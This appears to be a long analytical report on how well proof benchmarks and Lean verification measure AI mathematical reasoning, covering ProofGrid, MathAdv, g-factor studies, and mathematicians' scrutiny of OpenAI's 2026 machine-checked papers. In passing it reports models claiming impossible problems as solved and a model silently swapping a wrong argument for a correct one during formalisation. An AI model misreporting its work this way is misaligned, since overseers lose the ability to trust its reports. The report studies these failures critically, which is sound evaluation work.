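Another way to remove the burden of Lean is to use a language that a model can learn from the prompt. ProofGrid, a benchmark by Arkoudas and Batzoglou, does this with 15 tasks. Its main language is for propositional logic, where a typical short proof derives "p implies r" from "p implies q" and "q implies r". The letters stand for nothing in particular, so models have no library names to remember or theorems to look up. Models have to write proofs, check them, restore hidden parts and fill gaps.

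The results separate models that look almost equal on an ordinary mathematics test:

| Model | MATH 500 (final answers) | ProofGrid, simplest writing task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.0% | 94% |

If unfamiliarity with Lean were the only reason for low proof scores, those scores should have risen in a language this small. The scores of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek 3.1 did not, so these models also had trouble carrying out a deduction correctly. Both are old, and newer models do well on several of the basic tasks, though no model solves the hardest.

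Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often made inferences in the middle of a proof that they rejected as invalid when shown them alone, which a pass/fail score would hide. For example, a model might conclude p from "p implies q" and q in line 30, but answer correctly when asked whether that step is allowed. The researchers measured how well a model's proofs agreed with its separate judgments, and even the best models were often inconsistent. In such cases the model has the rule but does not apply it reliably, so the error is not due to missing knowledge or unfamiliar notation.

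The paper argues that abstract problems like these test "fluid intelligence", psychologists' term for the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned facts. That claim needs its own evidence, because logic textbooks are full of such exercises and language models have presumably trained on many of them. ProofGrid tests deduction more cleanly than Lean does, but it leaves out most of what makes mathematics hard, such as choosing a useful definition.

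### Whether training on proofs improves anything else

If formal proof draws on a general ability to reason, training a model to prove theorems should also make it better at other tasks. The three versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 in MathAdv allow a rough check of this. The developers started from a base model, trained it to imitate existing Lean proofs, and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts proofs itself and is rewarded when one succeeds.

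| Version | Lean proofs | Direct answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.3% | 25.9% | 53.1% |
| After imitation | 9.1% | 32.1% | 32.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.3% | 37.0% | 33.9% |

The final version proved nine times as many theorems as the base model. Its correct direct answers rose modestly, from 21 to 30 out of 81, but it became much worse at choosing the relevant theorem. All of that loss occurred during imitation training, and reinforcement learning recovered only a little of it. Part of the loss may be because the model had become less used to multiple-choice questions. Even so, training that improves a proof score can leave a model worse at a closely related task.

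*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found a similar difference between reinforcement learning and imitation in ordinary mathematics training. It compared many models trained to reason about mathematics and measured how far their gains extended to other tasks, such as science questions, programming, planning and conversation. Some models improved on these tasks and others became worse. Models trained with reinforcement learning consistently transferred their gains better than models trained by imitation, whatever their size or training data.

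*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) compared imitation with reinforcement learning in models trained only on mathematics. On tasks that need little reasoning, imitation improved a few skills and made others worse than before training. Reinforcement learning did less damage, but its gains outside mathematics were limited, and it mostly helped models keep the abilities they already had.

Both studies tested 2025 models on mathematics problems with ordinary answers rather than formal proofs. They make it plausible that reinforcement learning on formal proofs would do little harm to other skills, but they are much weaker evidence that it would improve a model at other tasks, such as planning a project.

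### Whether scores rise and fall together

Another approach is to look at many models and see whether those that do well on one test also do well on the others. Psychologists have done this with people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that scores on very different mental tests tend to go together. He proposed that they share a common factor, g. *AI Cartography* (2026) writes the simplest version for language models roughly as

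score = λ × g + the rest

where g belongs to the model, the loading λ shows how strongly a test item depends on g, and the rest is specific to the item or due to chance. If scores are on a standard scale, squaring the loading gives the share of variation that g accounts for. A loading of 0.81, for instance, means about 66%.

Most studies find one large factor:

- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 common benchmarks, and a single factor explained 75% of the variation.
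- *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found one that explained almost 70%, with up to three factors larger than chance would produce.
- An earlier study summarised in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) put the figure at 65.6%. The size of the model accounted for only a quarter of the variation in that factor.

A shared factor can have causes other than a shared ability, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives several. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so any two tests will correlate across a sample that includes both. Models also train on much of the same text, and their developers work to raise scores on the same well-known benchmarks. In Krakauer's sample of 19 models, one component explained 90% of the variation on five benchmarks, far above the 40–60% that is typical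 for people. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found a factor that explained 81.5% of the variation across six areas of creativity. If tests of creativity and tests of science both produce such a factor, finding one for proof would not show that proof is special.

The factor may also be weakening. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, Krakauer's main component explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024, when developers began to build models specialised for reasoning. The later figure comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence at most.

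*DEPART* (2026), a study of models in many languages, reports a contrary result for tests of reasoning. It split the variation in scores into parts due to the model, the benchmark, the language and their combinations. The largest part it reports, 46.3%, came from particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks. Typically, these deviations were about 12 percentage points, while a model's overall average differed from the rest by about 6. The paper concludes that mathematics, common sense and working out what a pronoun refers to are different abilities.

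These findings are compatible. A sample that runs from weak models to strong ones will show a large common factor because the models differ so much in overall ability. Each model's particular strengths matter more when the models are closer in ability, as they seem to be in *DEPART* and usually are in the comparisons that buyers and researchers make.

MathAdv tests systems on formal proofs in Lean as well as direct answers and multiple choice, whereas none of the five benchmarks in Krakauer's main analysis requires a formal proof. For the ten systems with all three MathAdv scores, we calculated a correlation of 0.84 between direct-answer and multiple-choice scores. Lean proof scores had a correlation of −0.02 with direct-answer scores and −0.26 with multiple-choice scores. In this sample, a system's proof score was a poor predictor of its other two scores.

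Ten systems are a very small sample, though, and four of them are versions of the same prover. The sample also mixes specialised provers with general models that received no error messages from Lean, and such a mix is about the least likely to show a correlation. Since then, general-purpose models with feedback have come to lead the Lean benchmarks, and they also do well on most other tests. The correlation would probably be much higher among current systems, but it would have the problem that Krakauer describes, because the newest models would lead on every test.

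### What a closed problem leaves out

The OECD divides AI ability into nine domains, including problem solving, vision, social interaction and the manipulation of objects. A formal problem is given as text with an exact meaning, so it does not test whether a system can see or manipulate objects.

It also does not test how a system deals with uncertain evidence. The random-walk problem in MathAdv is about chance, but the statement gives p, which the solver can take as exact. Someone studying a real process would have to estimate p from observations and decide whether the steps were really independent. A later observation could overturn the conclusion. This cannot happen in a formal proof, because a theorem that follows from some premises still follows when we add more.

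A Lean problem also does not test whether a system can handle a vague request, because whoever wrote the formal statement has already specified exactly what must be proved. If a manager asks for "a shorter version of the report", an assistant has to work out how short it should be and what has to stay, or ask.

Proof benchmarks and everyday tasks also differ in the reliability they require. Proof benchmarks often report pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. In an everyday task without a checker, the user needs every attempt to be right. A model that answers correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴).

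In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models for both kinds of success on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They were consistently right, across repeated tries and variants, on 85.8% of families on average, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Each of these models therefore sometimes failed on an average of about 19 families.

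Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. This affects how far a proof score generalizes, because longer reasoning is what has made models so much better at proofs.

Kelly and colleagues deliberately looked for weak spots, including an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. The error rates are therefore not typical of easy questions in general, but the failures show that a model that can solve PhD-exam-level problems can also make mistakes when counting mugs.

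Other recent tests found that models were inconsistent on professional work. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked a set of models 226 questions about satellite images and land records, three times each. Each of the six leading models answered between 11 and 28 questions (5% to 12%) correctly on only one or two of the three tries, and this happened most often on questions that involved mapping. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems in one set in every run. GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 in all three runs, although the two models' first-run scores were too close to separate them with confidence.

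Models working in Lean are not perfectly consistent either. The three runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on 72 AutoformBench tasks disagreed on up to five, or 7%, within the same range. But Lean identifies the failed runs, so the user can discard them, whereas three answers about a satellite image may all look equally good. As the engineering study's title indicates, models sometimes noticed that a problem was impossible but still reported it as solved. A Lean harness requires a proof, so it would not count such a report.

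Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. Formal proof is about as verifiable as a task can be. As evidence about open-ended tasks, they cite their own first tests of whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research, in which expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers.

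This is better evidence that a gap exists than that it is growing, which would take repeated measurements to show. Regular tests of this kind are planned. Some of the gap may also come from the marking, because a reviewer can reject a paper for being dull or badly framed, while a proof checker cannot reject a correct proof for such reasons. But real research has to satisfy reviewers too, and the ability to do so is part of what a proof score does not measure.

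### The case for proof as a test of reasoning

No test covers every ability, but deduction is an unusually important one. Someone who debugs a program, applies a tax law or plans an experiment has to work out what follows from what, often over many steps. If a system gets each step wrong 2% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will complete a 100-step argument correctly only 13% of the time. A long formal proof is therefore strong evidence that a system can either avoid mistakes or find and repair them, and few other tests check every step.

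Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that a deduction's conclusion is already contained in its premises only in a narrow technical sense, so skill at deduction is more than routine work. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the axioms of set theory, but nobody knew whether it was true until Andrew Wiles proved it. The proof also connected it to the theory of elliptic curves. Finding such a proof means choosing which of countless valid steps are worth taking, and this kind of choice is useful well outside mathematics.

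The reply is strongest for models that write the whole argument themselves. When a model has Lean's error messages, the checker finds the mistakes and the model only has to repair them. Repairing mistakes is a skill, but it depends on a checker to find them, and a tax adviser usually doesn't have one.

A second argument is that training on formal proofs might improve other skills, even if a proof score measures only one. Because a program can check proofs, developers can let a model attempt millions of theorems and reward it for each success, without paying anyone to grade the results. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), for example, uses a reward of 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it does not. This is reinforcement learning, the method that transferred better in the studies of ordinary mathematics.

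There is still little evidence that training on formal proofs improves reasoning on tasks without a proof checker. In DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, moving from imitation to reinforcement learning added four correct direct answers and about four correct multiple-choice answers, gains that chance could easily produce. A convincing experiment would train one copy of a model on formal proofs and another for just as long on something else, then test both on such tasks. The DeepSeek comparison has no second copy trained on something else, so even a large gain could have come from additional training of any sort.

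## What mathematicians find when they read machine-checked AI proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model. About 45% came with some Lean code. People rarely read benchmark solutions, because the checker's verdict alone determines the score. But mathematicians read some of these papers and found that "checked in Lean" can mean several things.

### OpenAI's October release

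The papers cover 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average effort at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking per result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so its solve rate was 9% if all 372 count and 6% if only the full solutions do. OpenAI had announced a rate of 45% a little earlier, but the figures are hard to compare without a fixed set of problems.

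Within days, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error and repaired 14 others. None of the three had Lean code, but this is only weak evidence that Lean keeps errors out. More than half of the papers had no Lean code, and the three count as one case if the same slip affected them all. Errors may also remain in papers that nobody has read closely. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

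### Four questions about a proof "checked in Lean"

In November the Xena Project, a blog about formalising mathematics in Lean, listed four questions to ask about any Lean code, particularly if an AI system wrote it:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

One of the most surprising results in the release, and a good test case, concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter are complex numbers with a real part between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis puts all of them at exactly 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in thin, narrowing regions at the edges of this strip. OpenAI's model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. Because they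 lie symmetrically around 1/2, none has a real part below 1/8 either.

The first question is about the statement. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's takes only nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function. A simplified version could look like this:

```
theorem no_zeros (s : ℂ) (h : 7 / 8 < s.re) : riemannZeta s ≠ 0
```

The statement is that the zeta function is nonzero at every complex number s with real part above 7/8. A careful reader would question the case s = 1, where the zeta function has no value, but Mathlib assigns it one, as it does for division by zero. The statement would be false if that value were 0, but it is about −0.98, so the convention causes no problem here.

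This check is quick because people have already reviewed Mathlib's definition of `riemannZeta`. Other statements need far more reading. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, because if a definition described the wrong group, the right one would usually be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. An open conjecture lacks this evidence. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

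Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38 have code that never states the paper's main theorem, according to the Xena Project. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its main Lean theorem is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which is an impressive result but not the conjecture. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes the Lean code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis also doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

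The Xena post adds that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. But Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI counted 300 "top-line results" as formalised. If the Xena count is right, the number of main theorems is closer to 250.

The second question, whether the code compiles, is the easiest for outsiders to settle. For the zeta function result, Leech and colleagues point to a separate public repository that replicates the check.

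Code can compile and still fail the third question, for instance if it defines a simpler function called `riemannZeta` before stating the theorem. Comparator guards against this. According to its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user supplies a challenge file containing the theorem's statement, its name and a list of permitted axioms. For the zeta function result, the challenge could be the line above with `sorry` in place of the proof.

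OpenAI provides its own challenge files. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, noze's check of an earlier OpenAI release, found `sorry` only in the challenge files. These files make the test easy to repeat, but someone still has to read them. The challenge for paper 194 states the corollary, so a solution that passes proves only the corollary.

To answer the fourth question, a reader can check the proof with up-to-date versions of several independent kernels, as the previous sections describe. The Xena author has no particular reason to expect OpenAI's proofs to fail any of these tests, but says that for many of the papers nobody has run them yet.

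Most of the problems seem to be in the statements. Every kernel accepted the 26 Lean files on Artificial Wasteland, but 13 sentences on the site overstated what the files proved. The site used AI agents to compare its sentences with the Lean statements, so the agents may have missed others.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Since 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars to anyone who can show whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can break down. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow can break down, along with a Lean version. De Domenico (2026) reports in *No, AI hasn’t officially solved Navier–Stokes. Yet* that about 10,000 AI agents had worked on the proof.

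Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that the Lean proof does not follow the written one. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. But they say a reader cannot rely on the written proof just because Lean accepted a different one.

They illustrate this with a small theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, while the original expression gives 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Lean confirmed the theorem, although the argument the model had been given was wrong.

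Something similar can happen whenever a developer tells a system to keep revising until Lean accepts the result. If a step in the written proof is false, or just awkward to formalise, replacing it can help the system produce a proof that Lean accepts.

#### Two mismatches

Bastounis and colleagues describe two places where the Navier–Stokes proofs differ. They asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies and checked the results by hand.

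One difference between the written proof and the Lean version is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns the solution of an equation that starts from a given function F. The written proof bounds the first m derivatives of the solution using the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest Lean theorem needs the first m + 5, so it is weaker.

Both versions appear to be right, and the written one is fairly easy to check. F is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the size of each wave is at most a constant times 1/|k|^(m+4). Solving the equation multiplies this by at most about |k|, by an earlier bound in the paper, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by at most |k|^m. That leaves 1/|k|³, which has a finite sum over all nonzero frequencies in two dimensions, so the bound holds. The Lean proof uses an extra derivative and sums 1/|k|⁴ instead. The final theorem does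 not need the sharper bound, since Lean accepts the theorem without it.

The other mismatch is deeper and comes in a later step, where the written proof compares two possible flows to show that they are the same. To do this, it has to bound the effect of pressure, and it relies on a theorem from the literature. The Lean proof splits the calculation differently, uses a more elementary fact and reaches a different bound, which includes a quantity that the written bound does not. Neither bound obviously implies the other. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment rather than at almost every moment.

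In these cases, Lean has not checked two of the paper's estimates as written. Anyone who wants to use the written pressure bound in other work should check it independently. The two mismatches do not show a mistake in the paper, and they are not enough to tell how much of the rest differs. OpenAI's description of the Lean code as a formalisation of the papers' results is accurate for the main theorem but not for every lemma in the proof.

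#### The theorem about translation

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general theorem about texts that refer to something that may not exist. They conclude from it that faithful translation by AI is "harder than any computational problem".

Suppose a textbook gives a polynomial with whole-number coefficients and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which

p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if N exists. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has a solution, such as x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so there is no N. Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses it would quietly set N = 0 and r = 1, and Lean would accept the result.

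The theorem shows that no program can decide, for every such polynomial, whether N exists, even if the program could solve the halting problem (the question of which programs eventually stop). More complicated versions of the definition make the task harder, without limit.

The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on a very strict definition of a faithful translator as one that, for every possible text, either translates it correctly or recognises that it makes no sense. No human could do that either. In practice, a translator can write "N exists" as an explicit assumption, or as a separate claim to prove, without knowing whether it is true. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so it does not estimate how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong. Neither of the Navier–Stokes mismatches comes from a problem that no program can solve. Better instructions and more checking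 might have prevented both.

#### Whether the written proof matters

The paper seems to have received no formal reply. A programmer might say that the mismatches are unimportant. In *We have proof automation now*, Langley (2026) writes that, in theory, once the statement is correct, only the existence of the proof matters. He was writing about software, where people want to know that a program works and seldom want to learn from the proof. Even there, he says the proof itself matters when people have to repair it after the code changes, or when it is so complicated that checking it uses too much memory.

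Langley's view is right, and the mismatches don't matter, when judging whether the formal theorem is true. But the Lean proof offers limited help to a mathematician who wants to know whether the 2026 paper correctly explains why fluids can break down, so experts have to read the paper as they would any other.

Mathematicians also have to decide whether OpenAI solved the problem people cared about. The theorem settles two cases of the official problem, known as C and D, in which a solver may choose a smooth outside force that acts on the fluid. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole", probably the freedom to choose this force. As with Erdős Problem 124, checking the proof cannot show whether the people who worded the problem meant to allow such a solution.

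A proof checker cannot show where a proof's ideas came from. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), by an anonymous Belgian researcher, describes a public statement in which the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster credits Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with the basic ideas for making flows break down under outside forces. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had extended these ideas with help from several AI models. OpenAI's paper lists only "OpenAI" as its author, so readers cannot tell from the title page what the company's staff and its agents each contributed.

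### What a count of solved problems leaves out

Someone has to choose the problems before the solved ones can be counted. Jiang and colleagues point out that besides solving problems, mathematicians choose questions, develop definitions, make conjectures and explain their results to each other. In the October release, OpenAI selected some 4,000 existing problems, so the model could not have raised its solve rate by coming up with a good new question.

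The count does not measure explanation either. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how Axiom's system produces a complete Lean proof and human mathematicians then write the account that journals publish. OpenAI wrote its papers by machine and has promised to improve the exposition in later releases.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that a Lean certificate cannot replace the reader's own doubts. He believes results that Lean has verified, but regards this as an appeal to authority. The mathematician David Bessis gives the example of the claim that a straight line crosses a circle at most twice. Someone who tries to picture a third crossing will fail, and in failing will begin to see why the claim is true. Someone who reads only that Lean accepted the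 claim learns that it is true, but not why.

Mathematicians already rely on many theorems whose proofs they have never read, so some appeal to authority is normal. However, the author of an ordinary theorem and usually a few other people have understood its proof, while it is possible that nobody has understood a machine-written one.

A solve count also doesn't measure how useful a result is for proving others. Four other papers in the release cite the one on the zeta function, and Leech and colleagues found a follow-up paper outside the release within days. The release also includes a proof that no program can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. That proof relies on two other new results in the release, so a gap in either would also be a gap in the proof. A solve count still records the three as separate successes.

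A theorem's significance can change after it is proved, even though a proof checker would still give the same result. In October the number theorist Frank Calegari described the zeta function result as a very strong intermediate step that nobody had imagined proving without also getting the Riemann hypothesis. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself followed a month later, and it covers everything the earlier result had established about the zeta function. The earlier paper still has its results about related functions, and its methods may be useful, but a mathematician would now value it differently.

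### The Fields medallists' statement and the value of an answer

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. In a passage that Bastounis and colleagues quote, they called solving problems "only a tool and proxy for achieving the primary goal of conceptual understanding". They warned that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy "fertile ground" for new ideas.

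The worry seems to be that mathematicians develop many of their best ideas while trying to solve a hard problem. If a machine solves it first, they may have less reason to look for those ideas, and the machine's proof may not contain them. It is too early to test this prediction about how people will respond, but the quick follow-up to the zeta function paper is a small sign that a machine's answer can also lead to further research.

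The case for answers is easiest to make when mathematicians have wanted to settle a question for decades. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December. Lean has accepted a proof of the main result.

The conjecture is about the four-dimensional sphere, the surface of a ball in five-dimensional space. It says that if we can stretch and bend another space into this sphere without tearing it, we can also match the two smoothly, with no corners or creases. In 1956, John Milnor found exotic spheres in seven dimensions, which match the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. Mathematicians later settled every dimension below seven except the fourth. OpenAI's six papers, dated 4 December, construct exotic spheres in four dimensions.

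Even if nobody could follow the proof, the answer would be worth having. Topologists no longer need to spend years trying to prove a false conjecture. They can study the new spheres and ask how many more there are, and they need to recheck any argument that assumed the conjecture. The Lean check is especially valuable now because it gives good reason to believe the theorem before specialists have had time to read the papers.

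Bastounis and colleagues agree that a bare answer can be useful, and give the Riemann hypothesis as an example. But they add that mathematicians cared about the hypothesis largely because they expected its proof to bring new techniques. Exotic spheres interest topologists for a similar reason. Proving that two spaces do not match smoothly requires finding some feature that distinguishes them, and topologists would like to use that feature elsewhere. The Fields medallists call problem-solving a tool. This is compatible with valuing the answer, but they object to treating the number of answers as the goal.

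### Attempts to measure the quality of a proof

If mathematicians care about more than correctness, it would help to measure some of the other qualities they value. A program can measure, for example, how well a proof reuses its own steps. Suppose an intermediate claim takes 30 steps to prove and the main proof uses it five times, at one step each. Together these take 35 steps, compared with 150 if the proof repeated the argument every time. But if the main proof uses the claim only once, stating it separately adds a step.

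In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) applied measures of this kind to Mathlib and to 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics.

| Measure | OpenAI's proofs | Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs that are longer with their intermediate claims than without | 40% | 13% |
| Share of the possible savings from reuse that the proofs achieve | 31% | 73% |
| The same share, for proofs that call no automation | 55% | 86% |

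Of every 100 steps that reuse could have saved, OpenAI's proofs saved about 31 and Mathlib's saved about 73. The gap is smaller among proofs that call no automatic tactics, but it is still large.

Aryal also found that the mix of steps in OpenAI's proofs differed from Mathlib's 5.8 times as much as random samples of Mathlib differed from the rest of the library. Allowing for automatic tactics reduced this ratio to between 3.4 and 3.9. The comparison does not control for subject matter, which may explain some of the difference. OpenAI's proofs are also longer than Mathlib's, but mainly because they use more automation.

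The comparison is a little unfair to the model because Mathlib's proofs went through review for a shared library, while OpenAI published some of its Lean code unfinished. Part of the gap may therefore reflect editing. Aryal also measured two human research projects, which are a closer match but a small sample.

These measures are also only loosely related to understanding. An author may state a claim separately, even if the proof uses it only once, to tell the reader what the next page is about. By Aryal's measure, this lengthens the proof for no gain, but a mathematician may find the proof much easier to read. The figures are better evidence of how economically the model organises its proofs than of whether anyone can learn from them.

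Language models can score qualities that a step count misses, such as significance or faithfulness to a source. Leech and colleagues report that the release solves 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI models produced that ranking. It may be a reasonable guide to what mathematicians have written about these problems, but it doesn't measure how important the problems are.

A project by Meta shows how badly model-based checking can fail. In spring 2026 its researchers announced that they had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. They had checked the translations for faithfulness mainly with other AI models. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who then read parts of the result. For one book, the researchers had reported 56% of the target statements as formalised, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian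 Nugent read the algebraic geometry and found that the system had proved exactly the parts that Mathlib already contained. These comments cover particular books, so they do not give an error rate for all 26. But the Lean code had compiled, and only human readers noticed that it was wrong. For AutoformBench, some of the same researchers had mathematicians write the statements.

Machine-checked proofs therefore still need human graders, even when nobody doubts the kernel. Someone has to check that the formal statement matches the problem and, if the written proof matters, read that too. Someone who knows the field has to judge whether the result is new and gives proper credit. Jiang and colleagues separate originality, significance and outside review from correctness in their framework for assessing research claims. The First Proof organisers likewise assessed correctness, exposition and attribution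 separately.

At First Proof's rate of about 30 specialists for 39 solutions, refereeing OpenAI's 722 papers would take more than 550 people. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on understanding major AI results, which may pay for some of the reading.
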